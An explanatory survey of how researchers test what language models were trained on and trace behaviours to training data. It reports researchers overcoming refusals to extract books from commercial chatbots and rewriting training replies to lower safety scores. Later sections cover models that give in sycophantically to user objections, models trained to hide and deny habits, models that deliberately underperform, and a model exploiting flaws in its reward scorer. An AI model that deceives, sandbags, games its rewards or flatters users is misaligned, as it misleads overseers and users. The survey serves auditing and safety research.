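A chatbot can be wrong about its own training data, so researchers who suspect that the data included a particular text usually test the model with that text. The most direct test is whether the model can recite it. Other tests use the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's words, which can reveal evidence of training that doesn't appear in any reply.

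### Completing a passage

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word or nearly so. The usual test takes 100 tokens of a text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that a model completes more passages when it is larger, when the passages appear more often in its training data and when the prompt is longer. Repetition probably matters because training on each copy raises the probability of the same tokens again. A larger model has more parameters in which to store a passage.

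A single try can miss a passage that the model would complete one time in ten. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculated the probability of the whole continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. This probability is normally tiny. Even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. They tested 14 open models on 200 books, starting a new passage every ten characters.

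The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that spread through file-sharing networks and which several developers used for training. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but the share varied widely between books. The table gives the share of each of two novels that three models, all trained on Books3, could complete with at least the stated probability.

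| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue, it reproduced nearly the whole 304-page book. They intervened only to insert the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter.

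*Sandman Slim* was in the training data, but hardly any of it can be recovered. A model's failure to complete a text is therefore weak evidence that it never trained on that text. The result also depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

### Famous quotations and matched controls

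A model that can complete a passage from a book may have learned the passage from another source. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model completed passages in four small areas of the book, all of them widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

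The team also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one novel, even the most likely passage was about ten trillion times less probable than the threshold. So if a model can complete a long, distinctive passage, that passage was almost certainly in its training data in some form.

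Short phrases are much easier to guess, so researchers have to compare completion rates, as Waight and colleagues did with phrases from Chinese state media. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 80 of 1,000 suspect phrases and 40 of 1,000 control phrases. The overall rate is 120/2,000, or 0.06, and the gap in standard errors is

*z* = (0.08 − 0.04) / √[0.06 × 0.94 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 3.8

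If the two kinds of phrase were equally easy to complete, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 6,000 tests. If the controls match the suspect phrases in length, subject and predictability, the gap is good evidence that the model trained on some of the suspect wording. As with the state-media phrases, it doesn't show which document the wording came from. It also doesn't prove that the model trained on any particular phrase, since about half of the 80 completions would probably have happened anyway.

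The calculation also assumes that the phrases are independent. If ten came from each of 100 articles, the model might tend to complete all or none of an article's phrases. If that made the variance four times as large, *z* would fall to 1.9, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in 17.

### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they answer the user instead of continuing a text, and many refuse to recite books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models from 2025 on 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. Each model's best single run on *Harry Potter* recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok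 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

These figures are poor evidence of which model memorised most, because the team used different settings for each. Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers overcame their refusals. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter, which partly explains its 4.0%. For the 11 books still in copyright, most attempts recovered no more than 10%.

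As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' stated cutoff dates. None of the models could continue its opening, but none could continue the opening of *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 novel that is in Books3. Here too, a negative result is weak evidence that a text wasn't in the training data.

Some of the remaining text resembled a book without copying it. GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters and similar events, but no matching passage long enough to count. A model could learn those characters and events from plot summaries and fan sites without training on the novel.

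### Recovering post-training conversations

Models can also reproduce their post-training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted Ai2's OLMo 2 13B with little more than the special marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. Such chat markers typically appear only in post-training. The model then wrote both a user's question and an answer. The team generated a million of these texts and compared them with the 939,000 examples in the model's supervised fine-tuning data.

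Comparing 100,000 model outputs with the training data letter by letter found almost no copies. This method missed cases such as a multiple-choice question that the model had reproduced with the same sum, answer and explanation but different incorrect options. The two versions scored 0.70 for similarity, below the usual cutoff of 0.9 for a copy. The researchers then switched to an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same pair scored 0.986, and the number of apparent copies rose at least tenfold.

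Matching by meaning finds more cases than matching exact text, but a match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than 50 identical tokens, especially in mathematics, where many questions resemble one another. Barbero and colleagues chose their similarity cutoff of 0.95 by looking at examples. A useful control would be to check how often a model's outputs are as close in meaning to similar conversations it never trained on.

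The results for reinforcement learning are more surprising, because that stage rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model trained this way, still reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Its base model, Qwen2.5 7B, might already have been able to reproduce them, so researchers compared the two models. Many questions were more probable after reinforcement learning, and the probability of some rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The model may have learned the general style of the questions as well as particular ones.

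Barbero and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 recovered examples. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on the original data on most tests, but it scored 50% on following exact instructions, compared with 66% for the other model. A company that distils another model may therefore be training partly on that model's training data. The method doesn't apply directly to closed chatbots, because their makers control the markers.

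### Testing a single document

A model may be unable to recite a text it was trained on, so membership tests check for a weaker sign: whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than it would have without training on it. The basic measure is the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token. The loss is low when the model predicts the text well.

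Loss alone is misleading because a nursery rhyme is easier to predict than a tax ruling, whether or not the model trained on either. Some tests therefore subtract a second model's loss on the same text, or divide the loss by the text's compressed size. Others compare the loss with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text, or use only its least probable tokens.

Researchers usually report accuracy as the AUC, the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five such tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for most kinds of text. The main exception was computer code, where it reached about 0.7.

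The paper gives two main reasons for the poor results. First, the models had trained on a huge collection only about once, which leaves little trace of most documents. Second, text outside the training data often overlaps with text inside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared somewhere in it. For code, the figure was 76.9%.

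Earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many used newer documents as their examples of text outside the training data. An article about a recent election contains names and events to which an older model assigns low probability, so a test can separate the two groups by date without detecting whether the model was trained on them. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) also attributes much of the earlier success to changes in language over time.

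It was still possible that the tests were failing because they were crude. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked this by training over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Each had trained on a random half of a text collection, so for any document the team had many models trained with it and many trained without it. They could then ask which group a new model's loss resembled more:

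score = *p*(loss | trained with the document) / *p*(loss | trained without it)

This comparison is close to ideal, and no outsider could afford to run it on a commercial chatbot. Even so, the AUC never reached 0.7 under normal training conditions, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. The AUC rose to 0.797 when the team trained a smaller model on the same data ten times, which fits the finding that repetition strengthens memorisation.

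Even the highest scores were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents that scored highest for one model, 713 had been in its training data, compared with the 500 expected from guessing. A score that high therefore multiplies the odds that a document was in the data by about 2.5. If only 1% of the candidates had been in the data, a document with such a score would have only about a 2.4% chance of having been there.

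Newer tests have produced similar results. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared 18 methods on data from pretraining, midtraining and post-training, after matching the documents inside and outside the training data and removing overlaps. The best method reached an AUC of 0.68. Carefully selected mathematics text was much easier to detect than anything else.

### Testing a whole dataset

A signal that is useless for one document can be convincing over thousands. Suppose training on a text shifts its score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUC for single texts is then only 0.53. But the average scores of 2,000 suspect texts and 2,000 comparable ones would differ by

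0.1 / √(2/2,000) ≈ 3.2 standard errors

which chance alone would rarely produce. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls this a different and much easier problem than testing one example.

Maini and colleagues proposed such a test in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). In their example, a writer suspects that a developer trained a model on the writer's books. A trusted third party compares the probabilities the model assigns to the published manuscripts with those it assigns to similar text that it can't have seen.

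The test needs similar text that the model was not trained on, which is hard to find. The writer could supply unpublished chapters, but an editor may have polished the published ones, and a test over thousands of passages would detect that difference as readily as it detects training. The comparison text also has to stay private, because training on both sets of text would erase the difference the test is meant to measure.

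Two later methods need less access to the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only a model's outputs, but fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect examples. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning the suspect model on part of the dataset and measuring how much its outputs change on the rest. The change is larger if the model had already trained on that dataset. This works on a commercial model only if the company lets customers fine-tune it.

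Identifying the individual documents a model trained on requires controlling errors across the whole list. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by limiting the expected share of wrong identifications. At a limit of 10%, a list of 200 documents should contain, on average, at most about 20 mistakes, though nobody would know which ones. The method also needs text that was definitely not in the training data.

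### Traces of watermarked text

A developer who wants to know whether others are training on its chatbot's replies can watermark them in advance. In one common method, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to mark part of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, as "green" before it chooses each new token. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

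Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same green tokens. If it hasn't trained on such text, the number of green tokens *G* among *N* should be close to *N*/4, and

*z* = (*G* − *N*/4) / √(*N* × ¼ × ¾)

Suppose 25.4% of 225,000 tokens are green. That is 900 more than expected, and *z* is about 4.4. If the model had not been trained on watermarked text, an excess that large would occur about once in 170,000 tests.

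The team had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 watermarked instructions with answers, then fine-tuned Llama 1 on mixtures of these and ordinary examples. The share of watermarked examples needed for detection depended on what the tester had. With a record of everything the Llama 2 model had written for the party suspected of training on its output, 1% was enough to bring the chance of a false alarm below 1 in 10 billion, even when the tester could see only the fine-tuned model's replies. Without that record, 5% was enough to bring the chance below 1 in 100,000 if the tester had the fine-tuned model's parameters, and a share of about 10% was enough if the tester had only its replies.

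The test can give false positives if it counts the same sequence of tokens more than once, or if the model repeats watermarked words from the prompt. When Sander and colleagues didn't exclude such repeats, a model that had never trained on watermarked text appeared almost certain to have done so. The false positives disappeared when they excluded the repeats.

Further fine-tuning on conversations written by people weakened the trace but didn't remove it. A positive result would be better evidence of distillation than a chatbot giving a rival's name, because an unrelated model wouldn't be expected to favour tokens chosen with a secret key. But the test works only if the first developer added the watermark beforehand, and the second may have collected the watermarked text from web pages without using the first developer's chatbot.

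### Traces of training order

Models tend to remember recent training examples better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues used this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) to test whether one model is a modified copy of another. They measured the probability that the suspect model assigned to each of the original model's training examples, then calculated the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which the original model had trained on the examples.

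The correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, but the test can use many examples to detect it. For a correlation ρ and *n* examples, the test statistic is about ρ√*n*. A correlation of 0.01 therefore gives a statistic of about 1 with 10,000 examples, which is negligible evidence, and about 10 with a million, which is overwhelming.

This test does not require finding comparable text. If the original developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model would predict the later examples better than the earlier ones only by chance, whatever they are about, so the probability of a false alarm can be calculated exactly. The calculation would not hold if the order weren't random. If the developer had sorted documents by date, for example, the later ones might be easier or harder for an unrelated model to predict.

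Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the chance of a false alarm was at most about 1 in 100 million. The test also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers had believed it was trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates. This could explain why Duan and colleagues had found that the model behaved unlike the rest of its family.

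Identifying a model from text alone is harder. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred, but required retraining the original model on the last part of its data in a different order. Both versions also require the order of the original training data, which most companies keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose just the order of its Wikipedia articles.

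### From use to behaviour

A text can leave a detectable trace without noticeably changing how a chatbot talks. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 documents that their test had correctly identified as training data, and found that even the easiest would take over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Text can also change a chatbot's answers in ways that reciting the text would not explain. Student models trained on lists of numbers, for example, came to favor cats in their answers about animals.

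Even a recited passage shows only what a model can do with a particular prompt. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce *Harry Potter*, but this doesn't show whether the book affected its advice about school or the names it chooses. To find out, researchers would have to compare it with a model trained without the book, or estimate the book's influence some other way. For the same reason, Waight and colleagues needed a training experiment as well as their phrase test.

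Knowing what a model was trained on doesn't show which texts caused a given behavior. OLMo 3's fine-tuning conversations are public, so nobody needs a test to find out what was in them, but reading them doesn't reveal which ones made the model better at refusing harmful requests.

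## Methods for tracing an answer to individual training examples

Data attribution goes further than a membership test by estimating which training examples affected a particular answer. Researchers usually define an example's effect as how much the probability of the answer would change if a developer removed the example, retrained the model and asked the same question.

Nobody can directly measure how every training example affects an answer, because that would mean retraining the model without each example in turn. OLMo 3's direct-answer round alone has 2.15 million conversations, so it would take 2.15 million more training runs. Each run would also need many repeats, because removing one conversation would usually change the model less than random variation between runs does. Researchers therefore use estimates that need less computation. The best studies check these estimates by removing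 a large group of examples and retraining.

### Matching the words of an answer

The simplest method is to search the training data for the answer's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Ai2's OLMo 2 models. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for an average reply.

The tool is fast because Ai2 sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. If a stretch of the reply isn't in the data, looking it up leads to the place where it would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries must contain the longest match. The tool therefore needs only one lookup for each position in the reply. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply, and shows up to ten documents for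 each.

In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem and calculated the number of ways to choose four things from ten, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210. OLMoTrace found the same calculation in the post-training data. The matching document is a plausible source, but a model that had learned the formula from other examples would write the same line, so removing the document might change nothing. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the reply or as evidence that it is true.

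Text can also influence an answer without matching it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on stretches of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on stretches longer than 15, because every new name broke the match. Word matching also could not have traced the Hitler identity to examples that never named him.

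### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate a training example's effect from the model's parameters, without retraining. Suppose a developer gives one example slightly more weight. The gradient of its loss, *g*_z, lists how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The parameters were also fitted to the other examples, which limits how far they shift. The curvature of the training loss, *H*, measures the strength of this limit, and the parameters end up moving in proportion to −*H*⁻¹*g*_z.

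To find the effect on a query (a question together with a particular answer), we multiply by the gradient of the query's own loss, *g*_q:

influence = *g*_qᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_z

A training example's score is the rate at which the query's loss falls as the example's weight in training rises. A positive score means the example makes the answer more probable.

Take a model with two parameters, where *H* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The query's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (2, 0) and example B's is (0, 1). If we ignore curvature and just multiply the gradients, A comes first:

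A: 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2  B: 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

Including the curvature reverses the order:

A: 1 × ¼ × 2 = 0.5  B: 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

A's gradient is twice as large as B's, but it acts on a parameter that the rest of the data constrains four times as strongly. The effects are also small. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, removing B should raise the query's loss by about 0.001, which makes the answer about 0.1% less probable.

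For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models using an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller tables. The full table for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would have 281 trillion entries, but the two smaller tables have only 16.8 million each. Some other methods compress the gradients. Others leave out the curvature and add up plain products of gradients from several points in training, which can change which training example ranks first, as the two-parameter example shows.

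The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the change in an example's weight is tiny. Neither is true when researchers remove thousands of examples from a large model's data. Because every example needs its own gradient, Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens, but it is practical for small fine-tuning datasets. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee scored 25,000 examples in about two hours on eight graphics processors.

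### Tests with a known cause

Researchers can test these methods by adding a known cause of some behavior to the training data and checking whether the methods identify it. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported such a test based on emergent misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, ranked all 12,000 by several methods, removed the top half and retrained the model. One method was a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

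| Method of choosing examples to remove | Bad advice among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model that reads each example | 97% | 0% |

Influence functions picked out a fair amount of the bad advice, but they did only slightly better than random choice, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The task was easier for the language model here than it would be with most side effects, because risky financial advice looks bad to a reader.

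Reinforcement learning is a harder case, since the model writes its own training examples, called rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduced BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution at this stage. Nautiyal taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten fine-tuning examples introduced the habit. Then, for the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a program picked about half of the rollouts at random and gave a large bonus to any that contained QZXBT.

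The bonus strengthened the habit. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, Nautiyal removed the rollouts that had earned the bonus and retrained the model. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change the share.

Ranking by gradient size alone, ignoring QZXBT, found these rollouts about as well as the targeted gradient methods did. About 40% of the rollouts the targeted methods ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. Ranking by size matched or beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs.

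This happened because a group of rollouts teaches the model nothing unless their scores differ, and the bonus created differences. Steps with a bonus therefore tended to have large gradients, whatever the rollouts contained. The targeted methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something, not the rollouts that taught it QZXBT. Within those early steps, every method scored close to chance. (It could hardly have done otherwise, because the test gave all the rollouts in a step the same gradient.)

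Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout and corrected for the probability the model assigned to the text. The gradient's direction now separated rollouts with QZXBT from those without it in two of three runs. In one of those two, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing, when measured on a fresh sample of rollouts from the same model, so one run is evidently not enough to show that such a method works.

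The gradient of the QZXBT token alone gave a more promising result, pointing in the expected direction in all three runs. In a whole reply, the many other tokens seem to obscure its signal. But a text search would find QZXBT immediately, and a behavior like flattery has no single token to look for.

### Removing and rewriting influential examples

Rosser and Lee also tried to remove seven ordinary habits from a chatbot, including bold type, liberal-leaning answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned OLMo 3's midtrained model on 25,000 of Ai2's reasoning examples. For each habit, they then removed the 10% or 25% of examples that ranked highest and trained again. This generally worked no better than removing examples at random, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but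 removing the top 10% didn't make the model say such things less often.

Most of these habits may not have come from the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, it still showed the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. OLMo 3's midtraining data already included assistant-style conversations, so any fine-tuning that makes the model act as an assistant could bring out the habits that go with that role. This fits the persona selection model well. When Rosser and Lee started from a model without midtraining, removing examples worked somewhat better.

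Refusal was different, because training on coding problems alone didn't produce it, but adding the examples that ranked highest for refusal did. Those examples therefore seem to cause it. The experiment used a small sample of the data and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so other habits might be easier to remove in a full training run.

Changing training examples may be useful even when removing them is not. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model admits that a question has no reliable answer. In one example, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply explains that Alice is fictional. The team selected 2.5% of the data this way for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

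Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their replies worked much better. Changing the replies to refusals made the models decline more often, and changing them to answers made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

The researchers found a similar pattern for harmful requests with OLMo 2 7B. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, deleting the examples that most encouraged refusal only lowered the model's safety score from 84% to 83%. The score fell to 42% when they rewrote the replies in those examples to comply, and to 63% when they did the same to random examples. On the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, the choice of examples made little difference, and the two kinds of rewriting lowered the score to 33% and 35%. Rewriting replies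 to encourage refusal also made the model turn down more harmless requests.

These results don't show that the original replies caused the behaviour, because training on a rewritten reply teaches the chatbot something that the original did not. The results are more useful for changing a chatbot's behaviour than for explaining it.

### Disagreement between methods

Another problem is that different methods often pick different examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five kinds of fine-tuning data. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate embedding model, or shared words.

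One test used a method's scores for two training examples to predict which of the two another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. The full rankings agreed even less.

Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the examples that each method grouped together. Word matching often grouped examples because they shared a prompt template, while gradients and embeddings more often grouped them by a similar kind of task or reply. They didn't test which method was right, and two methods could disagree because they measure different things. But they note that someone who wanted to blame a particular source for a chatbot's answer could try several methods and report the one that gave the result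 they wanted.

### Harmful requests with a word limit

Attribution has worked best on habits that many training examples visibly reward. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a flaw that OLMo 2 7B picked up in preference training. The model still refused plain harmful requests, but often complied when they included a formatting instruction. One prompt asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor.

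The method compares two changes in the model's internal activity, *a*, averaged over the tokens of a reply. The first is the difference between the model's replies before and after preference training, averaged over 150 prompts that show the flaw. Call this *v*. The second is the difference between the preferred and rejected replies in a training pair. The pair's score is

cos(*v*, *a*(preferred) − *a*(rejected))

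where cos is 1 if the two differences point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the pairs that scored highest, the preferred reply complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. One asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

The Goodfire team then changed the data and repeated the preference training. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. This is strong evidence that the pairs helped cause the flaw, because the team tested the retrained models instead of relying on the scores. The results measure the pairs' combined effect, though, so some of the 30,000 may have contributed nothing.

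A record of which model wrote each reply was at least as useful as the probe's scores. The preference data came from 20 models, and leaving out data from the four most problematic reduced harmful answers by 84%. Once the team had built the probe, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read every pair. Both alternatives worked better than the probe when the least data was removed.

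*Concept Influence* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why such a simple method can work. It replaces the single query in an influence function with a direction in the model's activity that stands for a concept, and shows that probe scores approximate the result and are about 20 times faster to compute. Researchers can also use the method to make a problem worse on purpose. The research institute FAR.AI reports in its summary of the paper that a model trained on a full set of insecure code scored about 1% on a measure of "evil", while one trained on the most influential part of the set scored about 10%.

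Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied 200 fine-tuning examples about refusal. They wrote a simple formula that predicts refusal from 75 features of a Llama model's activity, then measured how one training step on each example would change the formula. Many examples mainly affected features they weren't meant to, and retraining without such examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points. In a test that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, the formula predicted 69.6% of the outcomes correctly, only slightly better than the 68.0% from always guessing the more common outcome.

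### Emergent misalignment and web pages

Tracing a behaviour back to pretraining is harder because the data is much larger and researchers can rarely retrain the model. Vetter and colleagues tried it with the features linked to misalignment. They searched a million web pages from Dolma 3, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked the pages by how strongly each one activated 23 of the features on average.

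Some of the features responded to villains and domination, and others responded to a tone, such as sarcasm, in pages about many different subjects. A search for matching words would not have grouped those pages together. When the team fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 pages for each feature, the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases.

Even so, only the questions and answers that a language model wrote from these pages reliably caused misalignment. To see how much the pages' content contributed, the team also had the model write questions and answers from random pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% after training at the same learning rate on the set written from the top pages. The content therefore seems to matter, but part of the effect may come from training on text that a model wrote in a question-and-answer format.

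None of this shows that the models learned these features from the pages. Google, Meta and Alibaba haven't published the pretraining data for the models in the study, so nobody outside the companies knows whether it included any of these pages. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. A direct test would be to add or remove such pages during pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI.

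### Sycophancy without a single bad example

Sometimes there may be no particular examples to find. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked 1,000 factual questions that OLMo 3 7B could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. Some objections were mild ("Are you sure?") and others more forceful. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

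Nothing in the preference data obviously teaches this. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 examples, usually with good reason. In general, the preferred replies don't agree with users more than the rejected ones do. A language model classified 5.9% of the preferred replies as endorsing the user's view, compared with 6.4% of the rejected replies.

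The cause appears to be which models wrote the replies. Nearly half of the pairs contain one reply from Qwen3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. After training on these pairs alone, the model gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below what it was before training.

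They also trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of models writing the replies. If *s* is the rate at which a model gives in, then

ln(*s* of the preferred model / *s* of the rejected model)

accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained versions gave in. Training only on the preferred replies, without the rejected ones, had less than half the effect of ordinary preference training. So the model learned mainly from the difference between the two writers, even though that difference wasn't visible in any one pair.

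The team then tried Goodfire's method, but removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs had little effect. They also used logit-linear selection to pick the 25,000 pairs that should have taught sycophancy most strongly. Training on these raised the sycophancy rate by less than three points more than training on a random set of the same size.

These results show a weakness in the counterfactual definition of an example's effect. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs of this kind were enough to produce the full increase, and the dataset has 260,000. Removing any one pair therefore changes almost nothing, so by that definition no pair is responsible, although together they more than double the rate. The behaviour can still be traced to the two models that wrote the replies, because replacing them changes it a great deal. A developer could choose models that give in about equally often, or draw replies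 from a large pool of models, which raised the rate much less in OLMo 3.

The evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of conversation. Flattery might spread differently, and larger models might not respond to the data in the same way.

### Training a model to report its habits

To trace a behaviour, a developer first has to know that it exists. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train models to describe habits they have picked up in fine-tuning. The method has three steps:

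1. Fine-tune hundreds of copies of a model, each with a different known habit, such as playing down fire risks or adding spelling mistakes when asked to correct them.
2. Train one small set of extra parameters, the adapter, that makes each copy describe its own habit when added to it.
3. Add the same adapter to a new fine-tuned copy whose habits nobody knows, and ask about them.

A round of preference training then teaches the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

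The team tested an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and are trained to deny them. An AI agent using the adapter identified a model's habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool and 44% using the best tool that examines a model's internal activity. The agent had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success. On its own, the adapter described the right habit at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

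The adapter can also detect harmful fine-tuning that someone reading the data might miss. The team trained nine models to answer harmful requests in code, using examples that were either harmless or encrypted. They used the adapter to identify the hidden compliance at least once in seven of the nine models. Its reports never mentioned the code, so they gave little clue to the training data.

The adapter's account of a model can be incomplete in other ways. One model had learned 52 habits that all exploited flaws in the program that scored its replies. The adapter revealed 16 of them, compared with two that the model disclosed without it, but the adapter's output never mentioned the overall aim.

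False reports are a bigger problem. The adapter often attributes habits from its own training to models that don't have them. In a test, 33.0% of its reports on two models that deliberately did badly on certain tasks mentioned this behaviour, as did 15.8% of its reports on models without it. One such report therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is hiding its abilities. If a developer thought one model in ten did so, a single report would raise the probability only to about 19%, so the adapter's reports are best treated as suggestions of what to test.

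The adapter is also worse at finding habits that the model had before the adapter's training began. For two hidden habits, it correctly described the habit in 22% and 26% of its reports when the team added the habit afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when the starting model already had it. A developer could therefore use it more easily to check new fine-tuning than to look for traces of pretraining.
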